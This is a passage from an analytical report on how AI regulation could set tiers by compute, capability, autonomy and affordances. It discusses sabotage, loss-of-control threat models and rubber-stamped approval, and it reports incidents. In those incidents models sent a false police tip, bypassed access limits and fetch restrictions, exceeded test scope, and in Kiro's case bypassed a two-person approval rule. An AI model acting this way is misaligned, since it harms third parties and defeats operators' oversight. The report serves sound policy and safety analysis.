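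The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. This threshold also depends partly on autonomy, but it specifies what the model would achieve without human help. Under the current policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Another threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage important work. A system needs only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action to meet it, but must also be able to deceive, be heavily relied on by people, and have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic therefore still uses autonomy in its triggers but no longer treats it as sufficient by itself.

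### Why more autonomy can mean more risk

The simplest argument for this axis is that people have fewer chances to catch a mistake when a system acts without them. A user can delete an email that an assistant has drafted to the wrong customer, but can only apologise if an agent has already sent it. At ExxonMobil's A4 and above, people rely on the goals and limits they set at the start, so an error in those instructions may affect everything the agent does.

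Longer chains of action make this worse. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of its actions, and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

An agent that errs on average once in 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a run of 1,000 actions. If a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, the chance that at least one goes uncaught falls to about 10%. An agent may also build on an early error for hours, so a person who notices that error can prevent the later ones that would follow from it.

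Autonomy also removes a limit on scale. One person can closely supervise perhaps a few agents, but can start hundreds that need no supervision. A criminal could then run many frauds or cyberattacks at once without accomplices, who cost money and might talk to the police. Loss of control also requires a system that can act without a person prompting it.

More autonomy increases risk mainly when the actions have real consequences and the people involved could have improved them. Feng and colleagues point out that users may make the result worse if the material is too complex for them, and that full autonomy can be reasonable in a closed simulation.

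### Misuse, late changes and empty approval

Much misuse needs no autonomy. A person who wants to make a biological weapon can ask an AI a question, follow the answer in a laboratory, and then ask another. Human oversight protects against accidents and loss of control, but it offers no protection here because the person approving each step wants the harm. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons therefore concern how much a model helps people, and don't require it to work alone.

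Permission is also a difficult trigger for developers' duties because the deployer usually sets it after release. A customer can turn off approvals, and the developer may never know. A certificate would lapse if the customer added a new tool, but somebody would have to notice and report the change. A duty based on permission should therefore fall on whoever grants it. For example, a rule could require a company to keep backups before it lets an agent delete data without approval. Ability is a better trigger for developers' duties because they can test for it before release.

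Approval may also be a formality. If an agent asks for approval 500 times a day and each request needs a minute's thought, reviewing them all would take more than eight hours. Most people would start approving requests without checking them. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who catches only 10% of mistakes leaves a 59% chance that at least one gets through, barely better than the 63% with no reviewer. The agent would be rated L4 whether its reviewer was careful or careless.

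Feng and colleagues describe this kind of rubber-stamping as an open design problem, and add that a misaligned agent might exploit it to get risky actions approved. If the agent asked for approval less often, the reviewer could focus on important decisions, but the agent would have to recognise which those are. A regulator could test whether approval works by inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. This would be more informative than checking that an approval button exists, since a company could add one just to get a lower tier.

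### The four test cases by ability and by permission

The design tool is near the bottom on both measures. It can't plan or carry out a series of tasks, and it produces a design only when a person asks for one, so it would be L1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Its level on Morris and colleagues' scale is less clear, because their example for Level 4 is the use of AI in scientific discoveries such as protein folding. One assessor might rate the tool by that example and another by the description of who leads the work. Either way, the tool's danger doesn't depend on how independently it acts.

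The chatbot has little permission to act, since it only gives advice that a person must carry out. Its ability to act alone is harder to judge, because METR tests models with tools. A chatbot that matches a median skilled adult might complete fairly long tasks if somebody connected it to a computer. A trigger based on permission would give it the lightest duties until then. This is reasonable for accidents, but if the chatbot can explain how to make a virus, it needs filters even before it is connected.

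This axis works best for the administrator agent, provided that the tiers measure permission. The agent deletes data and changes security settings without approval, so it belongs at L4 or L5, and this is the first axis to put it in a high tier. A time-horizon threshold would miss it because its model has modest capabilities. Zheng and colleagues' two scores would show the gap between what the agent can do well and what it is allowed to do. The company could lower the agent's tier by requiring approval for deletions, which would also reduce the danger if the approver paid attention.

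In the two-version release, both versions can work alone equally well, and a customer could give them the same permissions. But as with performance and breadth, the public version's safeguards could lower its score, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity. The horizon would then partly reflect which subjects the developer had restricted, and checking those restrictions directly would be simpler and more accurate.

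## Affordances: what a system can reach and affect

Affordances are what a system's surroundings let it do. They include its tools, passwords, network access, money, running copies and users. Two copies of one model can have very different affordances. One might answer questions on a phone with no internet connection, while the other can move money out of a company's bank account.

Affordances are easy to confuse with autonomy. A program that plays a video game all night on an unconnected computer has a lot of autonomy and almost no affordances. A hospital assistant that acts only when a doctor types a command has little autonomy, but if it can change every patient's record, one misunderstood command could do great damage. A regulator who set tiers by autonomy alone would impose only light safety duties for the hospital assistant.

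### What a system can do where it is

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, argue that the amount of auditing should depend on both a system's capabilities and the affordances available to it. They distinguish three sets of capabilities:

- Absolute capabilities are what the system could do with any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now.
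- Reachable capabilities are what it could do with its present affordances and any others it could obtain from there.

Suppose a company gives a model an office mailbox. The model's absolute capabilities might include breaking into servers, but its contextual capabilities are only reading and sending email. If the mailbox receives password-reset links, the model's reachable capabilities also include whatever it can do with the accounts those links unlock.

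*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the same definition of affordances, and gives internet access, running code and prompting other AI systems as examples. A model's affordances partly determine how close it can get to the absolute limit of its capabilities. The *Playbook* treats permissions as a further control. For example, a sales agent may need the customer database, but its operator can let it read records without letting it delete them.

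A tier based only on what an agent can reach today would be too low for an agent that can extend its own access. A better method is to list what the agent can reach directly, add everything it could obtain from there without a person's approval, and repeat until the list stops growing. Security engineers trace an intruder's possible paths through a network in much the same way.

### Measuring reach and reversibility

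*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggested that lawmakers could limit their rules to systems that physically interact with their environment, which is an affordance, or to systems that make decisions without human involvement, which is a form of autonomy. But a yes-or-no test of physical interaction would put a robot vacuum cleaner in the same category as a robot that handles nerve agents.

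*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offers a finer method for agents, classifying them by the actions they can take with their tools and resources, such as running code or modifying documents. It recommends stricter controls for agents that can do more. It calls these actions "capabilities" and uses "affordances" for the system's components and design, so its "capabilities" are close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. Classifying actions is more informative than classifying tools, because one tool may allow several very different actions. For example, a connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can let an agent read other people's proposed changes and also make its own, but only making changes can break the software.

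Counting the actions available to a system isn't enough, however, because an agent with 20 harmless tools may be safer than one that can only send payments. The setting matters too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that a test of a system's classification ability means something different in healthcare or criminal justice than in entertainment recommendations.

Reversibility may matter even more. If someone can undo a share *r* of an agent's mistakes, a rough estimate of the loss is

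loss = mistakes × [*r* × cost of undoing one + (1 − *r*) × cost of a lasting one]

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes ten records a month, and each lost record costs $2,000 to recreate. Without backups, the loss is $20,000 a month. If backups restore 95% of the records at $20 each, the loss falls to $1,190 a month, even though the agent's ability and autonomy haven't changed.

Backups don't help if the agent emails the records to a stranger. Permission to read data sounds safer than permission to change it, but nobody can make a stranger forget a medical history. A scale of affordances therefore has to consider disclosure as well as damage. One possible version is:

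| Tier | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | produce output that a person must act on | a chatbot without tools |
| 2 | change things that its user can easily restore | an assistant that edits a private calendar |
| 3 | take actions that affect outsiders or are costly to undo | an agent that sends emails or spends money |
| 4 | cause lasting harm to many people, or extend its own access | an agent with full rights on a company's servers |

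Many of a system's affordances are easier to check than its model's abilities. An assessor can read the permission settings and try to restore a deleted file, and two competent assessors should get similar results.

But a trigger based on affordances alone would cover far too many systems. An ordinary backup program can read and overwrite every file in a company, yet it needs no AI safety duties because its behaviour is predictable. It would be in Tier 4 on this scale, just as the chess engine Stockfish is at the top of a scale of performance. A workable trigger must also require some minimum ability.

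### Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold of this mixed kind, called "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In version 3.4, Anthropic applies the threshold when a system is heavily relied on, has extensive access to sensitive assets, and has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

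Thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, which concern chemical and biological weapons, depend on what a model can help people do, whereas the high-stakes threshold depends largely on where an organisation has put the model. This threshold doesn't require evidence that the model is misaligned, because it concerns what the model could do if it were.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies. A model that writes much of the code that trains and tests its successor could give the successor a flaw and alter the tests to hide it. The company might then release the successor or use it to build another model before anyone found the altered code, and deleting the code would not undo the consequences. Anthropic thinks the threshold may later apply to systems in governments.

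The recommended duty is to make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument may be fairly simple and rely on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to also need some combination of tests showing that models cannot sabotage work unnoticed, monitoring, code review, restrictions on what each model can reach, and evidence that models do not tend to deceive people. As with its other industry-wide standards, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will always meet this one. It plans to issue regular reports describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the level of risk.

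A developer can satisfy part of this duty by reducing affordances. Restricting a model's access makes sabotage harder and may also bring the model back below the threshold. This is a reasonable way to get a lower tier because it also reduces the danger. A developer who gets a lower score by testing with poor tools has not changed the model.

The threshold is vague, though, because Anthropic gives no number for "extensive access" or for how much reliance is too much, so two assessors could easily disagree. A company could make it more exact by counting the training code repositories that a model can change without a second reviewer, or by measuring the share of safety tests that the model wrote. These figures would not show what the model would do with its access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems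 might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify. That is a good reason to base the trigger on access, which outsiders can check, and to leave the harder question of intentions to the argument that follows.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses this threat. Constantin reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" in February to "low", and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also argues that customers' use of the models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside the company. This makes sense if affordances matter, because customers' agents do not normally access Anthropic's training code.

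METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

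The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can't confirm what the company's agents could reach. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If METR is right, affordances alone are a poor measure of this risk. They limit how much damage a system could do, but the system must also be able to use its access unnoticed. If a company gave the same access to a weak model and a much stronger one, both would fall in the same affordance tier despite posing very different risks.

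METR's reasoning also holds only for a limited time. A company can replace the model behind an internal agent overnight and keep all the agent's passwords. The affordance tier would not change, but the argument that the model was too weak to do serious harm might no longer hold. A rule based on access should therefore require a new assessment whenever a more capable model takes over a role with sensitive access.

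The opposite mistake is to consider access only once a system is highly capable. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by requiring only moderate ability, so the developer has to start making its case while that is still easy to do. Affordances seem best used in a trigger to identify where a failure would matter. Tests of the model can then help to show how likely a failure is.

### One model released as Fable and Mythos

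Affordances also include who can use a model. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, but only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards.

It isn't obvious which of them should be in the higher tier. Fable has far more users, but each Mythos user can draw on more of the model's ability. A simple estimate shows how these differences can offset each other:

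people who get dangerous help = users × share with harmful aims × share who get past the safeguards

Suppose Fable has 100 million users, one in a million wants to do serious harm, and 1% of those people get past the safeguards. On average, one person gets dangerous help. Now suppose Mythos has 5,000 users and no relevant safeguards, and one in 10,000 users has harmful aims. This share is higher than Fable's because attackers have more reason to seek out Mythos. The expected number of people who get dangerous help is then 0.5. If poor vetting raises the share to one in 1,000, the number is 5, and Mythos becomes the more dangerous version. These figures are invented, but they show that the ranking depends on how well the safeguards and vetting work, neither of which is a property of the model.

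The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw what a model without these safeguards may do when it also has internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5, an earlier version, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The model's task score alone would not have revealed this harm, because it occurred outside the simulated network.

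### How a small model sent a false tip to the police

A system can affect strangers without being unusually capable. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model used the form to report that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

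Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

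Filling in a web form takes very little skill, and Haiku would not have crossed any threshold for dangerous capabilities. The web connection made the harm possible. Better instructions might have prevented it, but only if the model followed them, whereas a browser that could not submit forms would have prevented it regardless of the model's behavior.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October along with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In each case, the model reached something that its operators or a site's owners had tried to block. A list of an agent's permitted tools can therefore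 understate its affordances. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal effects and considered them much less serious than incidents it had reported earlier.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A developer can make this kind of change quickly, while training a model to have better judgement may take months. But a test without internet access gives less evidence of how a model will behave once customers connect it to the internet.

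A developer may not know what its own models can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

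Anyone who classified these models from the test's documentation would have put them in too low a tier. Affordances may be easier to measure than abilities, but the assessor has to test the system's connections to measure them. Trying to contact an outside website from inside the supposed simulation would probably have revealed the mistake before the tests began.

Access was only one cause of these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them and the AISI incident to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model without these faults might have done no harm with the same connection. Restricting access is still useful because it doesn't depend on the developer finding every such fault.

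### When customers change what a system can reach

A tier assigned at release may be wrong within a day, because a customer can give an agent a new password in seconds. But software can record when access is granted, so a law can attach a duty to that event. The duty would then take effect when the danger increased, which is hard to achieve with a test of the model.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances. Requiring a second person, who doesn't work with the agent every day, to approve any additions would make this harder.

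As with permission to act without approval, the duty should fall on whoever grants the access. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may see that a customer has added a tool for running commands, but not whether those commands go to a test machine or a hospital. The customer knows where they go. The developer can still supply cautious default settings and state which tools it tested the model with. Small customers may be bad at judging risk, but they can follow a short list of requirements, such as keeping backups the agent can't reach.

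The American laws on frontier models don't cover companies that only run somebody else's model, so a trigger based on affordances would need separate rules for those companies.

### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The downloader then chooses the model's tools, permissions and number of copies, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. The developer can't withdraw the model, and may never learn who is using it.

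For these developers, the affordances at the time of release are almost irrelevant. They have to assume someone will give the model any tools a plausible attacker could obtain. Every open-weight model would then be in the same high tier for affordances, so the decision to publish would have to depend on the model's abilities. Publishing also makes an arrangement like Fable and Mythos impossible, since anyone who downloads the safeguarded version also has the weights of the other.

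Affordances remain a partly useful axis after a developer publishes a model's weights, because a hospital that runs the model on its own servers can still control what the model reaches. The hospital's duties could be the same as if it had rented a closed model, since a deleted record is lost either way. Affordances are therefore a reasonable trigger for the duties of identifiable users of open-weight models, but not for preventing misuse by others, such as a criminal who runs the model in private.

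### Theft and use inside the company

A duty that begins when customers get access comes too late to prevent earlier theft of the weights, and a thief can give the stolen model new computers and tools. The duty to guard the weights should therefore depend on what the model can do, or on a forecast of its capabilities from its training compute. This objection has no good answer if tiers measure only affordances.

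Internal use of a model is a deployment even if the company never sells the model. An agent inside a developer may have better access to training code and safety tests than any customer's agent. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A rule can cover internal use by triggering safety duties when a model is first connected to a sensitive asset, whether or not the model is on sale.

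Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. But a model could alter training code on its first day of use, so assessing it before giving it access to that code would be much safer.

The policy is also voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable while the methods are immature, but a company under commercial pressure is badly placed to decide alone how much access its own agents should have.

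Outsiders can examine companies' internal use of AI if the companies give them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### The four test cases by what they can reach

The design tool would be in Tier 1 of the scale above because it produces protein designs that a person with a laboratory has to make. That tier is misleadingly low, since the danger comes from what a skilled user could do with the designs. If a laboratory connected the tool to equipment that made its designs automatically, the tool would move up the scale, and the risk would rise too. Restricting who may use the tool would reduce its affordances, but a regulator would know to do this only after finding out what the tool can design.

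The chatbot is in the same tier, since it has no tools. Its main affordance is its users. If 50 million people rely on it for medical advice, one repeated error could hurt many of them, even though the chatbot has no access to hospital computers. The scale should therefore include the number of users and how much they rely on the answers, as well as tools and passwords. Even then, it would not measure whether the chatbot can explain how to make a virus.

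The administrator agent is in Tier 4, and this axis describes its danger better than any of the others. It can delete data, and because it can create accounts and change security settings, it may be able to extend its access to systems that nobody meant to give it. The company can take away the agent's right to delete, which is more dependable than the autonomy axis's remedy of requiring approval for each deletion, because it doesn't rely on an approver paying attention. But if the company keeps the access and installs a more reliable model, the tier stays the same although accidents become less likely.

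In the two-version release, the public and vetted versions would fall in the same tier by compute, breadth or underlying ability, but their affordances differ. The vetted version has fewer users but lets each of them do more. Ranking one version above the other would hide the different duties each requires. The developer has to keep testing the filters on the public version, and has to check applicants and watch for stolen accounts on the vetted one. A version's tier may also change after release. A security researcher who connects the vetted version to a live network gives it far more reach than one who keeps it in a sealed laboratory, though both researchers passed the same check.

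## Which axis tracks risk best, alone or combined

No single axis places all four test cases correctly. In the table below, "too low" means a system would not trigger duties that are warranted by its danger. Autonomy has two rows, one for what a system can do alone and one for what its operator lets it do.

| Axis | Design tool | Chatbot | Administrator agent | Two-version release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
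| Training compute | too low | depends on how the developer trained it | too low | same tier |
| Performance | high, but so is a chess engine | middling, whatever it knows about weapons | too low | same tier, unless tested as released |
| Generality | too low | high, whatever it knows about weapons | depends on its model, not its access | same tier |
| Dangerous capabilities | high, if a threshold covers biological design | right | too low | same tier |
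| Autonomy (ability) | too low | uncertain | too low | same tier |
| Autonomy (permission) | too low | low, which is right only for accidents | right | same tier |
| Affordances | too low | low, unless the scale counts users | right | can differ |

No axis reliably ranks both the design tool and the administrator agent high, even with more accurate tests, because the tool's danger comes from a skill and the agent's comes from its surroundings. In the two-version release, both versions should share a tier for deciding how well to guard the weights, but not for deciding who may use each version.

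Measuring dangerous capabilities or affordances gives the fewest wrong verdicts. The two axes fail on different cases, so using both would cover all four. But the cases are imaginary and deliberately extreme, so counting correct verdicts doesn't show how often an axis would give the right verdict on real systems.

### Scores on the five criteria

The next table rates each axis on the first criterion, tracking risk, separately for each of the three routes to harm. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments for each axis, not measurements.

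| Axis | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control | Easy to measure | In time | Hard to game | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | poor | poor | poor | good | good | fair | developer |
| Performance | fair | poor | fair | fair | fair | poor | developer |
| Generality | poor | poor | fair | poor | fair | poor | developer |
| Dangerous capabilities | good | poor | fair | fair | fair | poor | developer |
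| Autonomy (ability) | poor | poor | fair | poor | fair | poor | developer |
| Autonomy (permission) | poor | fair | fair | good | fair | poor | mostly deployer |
| Affordances | poor | good | fair | good | fair | good | mostly deployer |

Dangerous capabilities track misuse risk best because they are the skills an attacker lacks. Affordances track accident risk best because they limit how much damage a mistake can do. Permission tracks accident risk only moderately well because it leaves out what the agent can reach, and performance tracks it poorly because it puts more reliable models in higher tiers.

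No axis is better than fair at tracking the risk of loss of control. To escape control, a system would need the skill to get around its operators, enough freedom to act, and access to something that matters, and each axis measures only part of this.

An assessor can read many permissions and affordances from a system's settings. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from an agent's orchestration code, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools, which is cheaper and safer than running the agent. An assessor can tell from the code that an agent must wait for approval, but not whether the approver reads the requests.

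Permission is easy to game. So are tests of ability, because a developer can lower a model's score by testing it with poor tools. Affordances are harder to game because a developer who removes a model's access to lower its tier also makes it less dangerous. Affordances rate only fair on timing because they come too late to protect the model's weights from theft before release.

### Evidence from incidents

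Very little data relates any axis to actual harm, and most of it concerns autonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself. The share with real harm, rather than a demonstration that harm was possible, rises steeply with autonomy.

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Partly autonomous | Fully autonomous |
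|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records with real harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Real harm in attacks and malfunctions only | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |

The second row suggests that most of this rise comes from differences in how events become public. Many records describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, and such records almost never involve real harm. They make up 92% of the records for assistants but 44% of those for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend.

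Even the adjusted figures aren't accident rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. The registry also can't be used to test whether affordances track risk, because it doesn't record which tools the systems had in any of the 487 cases.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they took different forms. The high-autonomy incidents included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. This suggests that a low autonomy level doesn't rule out any kind of failure, though it may limit the consequences.

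One of their examples closely resembles the administrator agent. In 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The approval rule would formally have put Kiro in a fairly low autonomy tier, but its access would have put it in a high affordance tier, which was the better guide to what happened.

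Other incident studies have similar limits. *The Law of Stop* (2026) found that people were more likely to stop a harmful AI system if it was more autonomous, but this measures their response, not the harm. Its data also included very few truly agentic systems. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the incidents involving self-driving vehicles were rated negligible or minor, which leaves little variation in severity for an axis to predict.

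Data on ordinary use avoids some of these problems. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

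These ratings support separating autonomy from danger, but they are a model's estimates of risk rather than observations of harm. Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated. The data dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and about half of it comes from software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes.

Experiments could provide better evidence. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates past incidents and changes one element at a time to see whether harm falls. Following each tool's output with a note describing the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models tested, and cut it to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had not changed, so their surroundings affected how often they did harm.

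Researchers could use this method to compare the axes directly by changing only the model's access, then only its approval rule, then only the model itself. Incident records may also improve. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases depend on public reports and voluntary submissions, whereas EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Until better data exists, the case for any axis or combination of axes rests mainly on arguments about how harm happens.

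### How the combining rule changes the ranking

Suppose a regulator rates two systems from 0 to 4 on dangerous-task performance, generality and autonomy. A design tool gets 4 for dangerous-task performance and 0 for the other two. A broad agent gets 3 for all three.

| | Design tool | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-task performance | 4 | 3 |
| Generality | 0 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 3 |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 |
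| Average | 1.3 | 3 |
| Number of ratings of at least 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 0 | 27 |

The maximum ranks the tool higher, while the other three rules rank the agent higher. Nothing about the systems has changed. Each rule makes a different claim about how harm arises:

- Taking the maximum assumes that one extreme property is enough for serious harm.
- Taking the average assumes that strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another.
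- Counting high ratings assumes that danger comes from several strong properties occurring together. It also ignores differences on either side of the cutoff, so a system rated 2 on everything counts the same as one rated 0.
- Multiplying assumes that every property is necessary, so one zero makes the system harmless.

The average also depends on which numbers the regulator assigns to the ratings, even though the ratings only rank systems. If the regulator changed the top rating from 4 to 10, the order on each axis would stay the same, but the tool's average would rise to 3.3 and exceed the agent's.

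For misuse, the maximum tracks risk best, provided the regulator takes it over dangerous skills only. The design tool can't plan an experiment or act alone, but a trained biologist using it can do both, so the tool's zeros are not very reassuring. In loss of control, no user fills such gaps. A system that can't act alone, or has no access to anything important, can't make up for this by being very good at biology. Multiplication therefore fits that risk better, although a system might obtain some missing access for itself.

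For accidents, there is a way to derive the rule. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, start from the assumption that a loss requires a failure that takes effect before anyone stops it. The expected loss per decision is then

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation level) × average size of the harm

In the paper's invented example, a bank uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. If the bank automates nearly everything and 85% of failures cause harm, it loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, it loses $225,000. The bank could reduce its losses by the same amount without more review by cutting the failure rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

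The formula helps explain why several axes measure accident risk poorly when used alone. Reliable performance lowers the probability of failure, permission affects how many failures get through, and affordances limit the size of the harm. If the probability of failure, the number of failures that get through, or the size of the harm is low, it can offset high values of the other two. A scheme based on the maximum would not account for this.

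The formula treats the failure rate as independent of automation, which may be wrong. A bank might test a fully automated system more carefully, or use it on harder cases. Srivastava and Sah also leave measuring these quantities to future work, and their one real case shows how hard that is. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% chance of failure by treating this loss as an average, but a single loss isn't enough to estimate how likely it was.

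### Counting strong properties: the Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes setting a system's tier by the number of these properties in which it is strong, with a separate top tier for very large amounts of compute.

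| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | strong in none | none | none |
| 1 | strong in one | none | safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | strong in two | registration | official approval of an estimate that limits the risk of major harm |
| 3 | strong in all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a permanent off-switch |
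| 4 | over 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit | same |

A system is strong in autonomy if it can do tasks with many steps, or take complex real-world actions, without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best, and across a broad range of tasks if it is general.

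Keep the Future Human, an essay by Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, explains the reasoning behind the overlap. In it, he argues that systems with only one of the three properties are the least problematic, and that those with two have wider uses but higher risk. This is a reasonable account of loss of control, which probably requires a system with all three. It works less well for misuse, and Aguirre warns that an AI system isn't safe merely because it is more of a tool.

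The design tool is strong only in intelligence, so it would be in Tier 1 and would have to pass an audit. That is better than the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which would probably miss it. But AlphaFold is also in Tier 1, and the same rule would put a chess engine there. The Institute's examples list MuZero, a program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, so counting strong axes would put it in Tier 2, above a tool that designs dangerous proteins.

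The chatbot would also be in Tier 1, since it is general but only as good as a median skilled adult. The administrator agent would be in Tier 2 if its underlying model counts as general and in Tier 1 if not, even though its access would be the same in either case. Both models in the two-version release would be in the same tier if customers ran them the same way.

The compute limit overrides the count, so a model above 10^27 operations would be in the prohibited tier even if it were weak in everything. That may be useful as a precaution against unknown abilities, but it gives the top tier a different meaning from the others.

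### Taking the highest tier on any axis

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* uses the maximum. It gives a system a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four axes, and the highest becomes the system's tier:

- Capability combines training compute, general benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities. The dangerous-ability tests should carry the most weight at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
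- Autonomy runs from answering direct prompts to obtaining resources, starting other agents or changing how the system itself runs.
- Domain consequence is higher for systems specialised for, or used in, fields such as biological design, defence and critical infrastructure.
- Usage and safety covers the system's declared purpose and the evidence that its safeguards work.

A declared purpose can raise a system's tier but not lower it, so a developer can't get a lower tier by calling a powerful system educational. If the developer hasn't shown that the safeguards work, a regulator can put the system in the next tier up until the developer provides that evidence.

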